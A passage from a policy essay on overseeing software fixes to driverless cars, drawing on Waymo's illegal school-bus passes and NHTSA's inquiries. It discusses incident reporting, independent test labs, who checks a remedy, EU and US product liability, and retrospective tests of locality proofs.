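A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone may not fall under the order. NHTSA's first school-bus investigation began with a media report, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), even though Waymo's own monitoring had also detected a case. The agency still lacked information a month later. On 24 November, a week after the rollout ended, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had developed or installed a suitable fix.

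One remedy is to extend reporting to serious traffic violations. California's AB 1777 moves in this direction by letting police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Companies can object that thousands of minor reports would bury the important ones, and that a firm with thorough monitoring would look worse than one that overlooks its failures. A narrower duty would cover any violation of a rule that the company certified its controller to obey. Such a violation always matters, because it means the proof is wrong or one of its assumptions is false.

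To reproduce a failure, an investigator needs the exact software version, the sensor recordings, and the simulator or test vehicle on which to run them. Waymo owns its whole fleet and holds nearly all of this. NHTSA asked it for video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after, synchronised with the car's planned path and its predictions of what others would do. The agency also requested every relevant software change since March 2020. A company that fails to answer faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

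Outside researchers get much less information. In the public copy of Waymo's answers about the Santa Monica crash, the spaces below some of NHTSA's questions are blank. The school-bus violations are known in such detail partly because Austin's buses carry their own cameras. Few of the places where a learned controller might fail have a similar independent recording.

Companies could deposit the recording and software for each serious failure with a regulator or a neutral laboratory, where approved investigators could replay it. Manufacturers would object that this exposes trade secrets and that street videos show children and other bystanders. These concerns justify controlling access to the deposit, but not leaving the only copy with the company under investigation. Maintenance costs are a more serious problem, because without upkeep a simulator that reproduces today's software may stop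 working after a few updates.

### Who checks the remedy?

Waymo validated its own school-bus fix before installing it. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that after the update, the company said it believed its cars were better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo refused the school district's request to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off hours until it could guarantee compliance. Nobody outside the company had the information to settle the dispute at the time, and NHTSA began its inquiry into the fix almost a year after the rollout.

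The NTSB is independent of both Waymo and NHTSA, but Lung and Carlson (2026) note in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that it can only make recommendations, which companies usually follow. Its investigations also take a year or more, while a fleet's software may change every few weeks.

NHTSA can run its own tests, as it did on Tesla's warnings, and it can close a case when it accepts a company's updates. In April 2026 it ended an inquiry into a Tesla feature that lets owners move a car remotely. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that Tesla had improved the feature's ability to detect obstacles and blocked cameras. The agency considered the incidents too rare and minor to justify further action.

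An independent laboratory could test repairs on scenarios that the manufacturer has not seen. For the school buses, these would include the recorded failures and variations on them, such as a bus on a side street or one whose stop arm is only starting to extend. The manufacturer would have to state the expected reduction in failures before the test, so that nobody could choose a favourable measure afterwards. The main objection is delay, which a regulator could address by letting urgent fixes be deployed immediately under temporary operating limits that end only when the laboratory has confirmed the result. The laboratory would also need new scenarios regularly, because companies would soon train their policies on the old ones.

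A proof can speed up this work if the manufacturer also provides the model and the list of changed states. The laboratory can then check the certificate with its own verifier and spend its test time on the patched region and the model's assumptions.

### Who is liable when a repair causes an accident?

Suppose the braking patch causes a rear-end collision. The manufacturer chose to install the patch. It may have used another company's repair tool and a university's verifier, and an authority may have approved the result.

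The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and an injured person does not have to prove negligence. The manufacturer remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce, and can also be liable for a defect that persists because it failed to supply a necessary safety update. Another company that substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability for the part it changed.

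Under the directive, a court can also order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict it. Verification records could weaken that defence. If a verifier had reported a possible collision and the engineers had dismissed it as a false alarm, a claimant could use the report to show that the defect was discoverable.

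That gives companies a reason not to run the verifier, since they would then have no such report. It would be better to require the analysis for certain controllers, so that a company could not gain by avoiding it. Some lawyers would instead protect safety analyses from use in court, but injured people would then lose some of the best evidence about what went wrong.

In the United States, liability for these accidents mostly depends on state law. In federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier version was defective. This rule of evidence removes one reason to delay a fix, but it gives no protection when the repaired version itself causes an accident.

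### Testing the locality argument on old repairs

Regulators could find out, without any risk on the road, whether it is safe to reduce testing on the basis of locality proofs. A manufacturer would select, say, 50 past repairs for which it still has the old software, the new software and the full set of tests. For each repair, engineers would use the proof to predict which test results could not change, then run all the tests to check the predictions.

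If the proofs are right about the whole system, the supposedly unaffected tests will give the same results as before, apart from differences that also appear when engineers run the old software twice. Even one other difference would be valuable because it would reveal how the change affected behavior outside its region. Waymo's August 2025 release would be a good case to include because an analysis of the prediction component alone would have missed the release's effect on cars waiting for school buses, while an analysis of the whole driving system might have caught it.

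Evidence that local repairs stay within their regions would give the FDA a reason to accept plans for a class of such repairs, and vehicle authorities a basis for approving a patch after testing only the affected runs. If repairs often changed behavior outside their regions, authorities would be right to demand the full set of tests after each one, and manufacturers would need temporary operating limits to keep people safe during testing.
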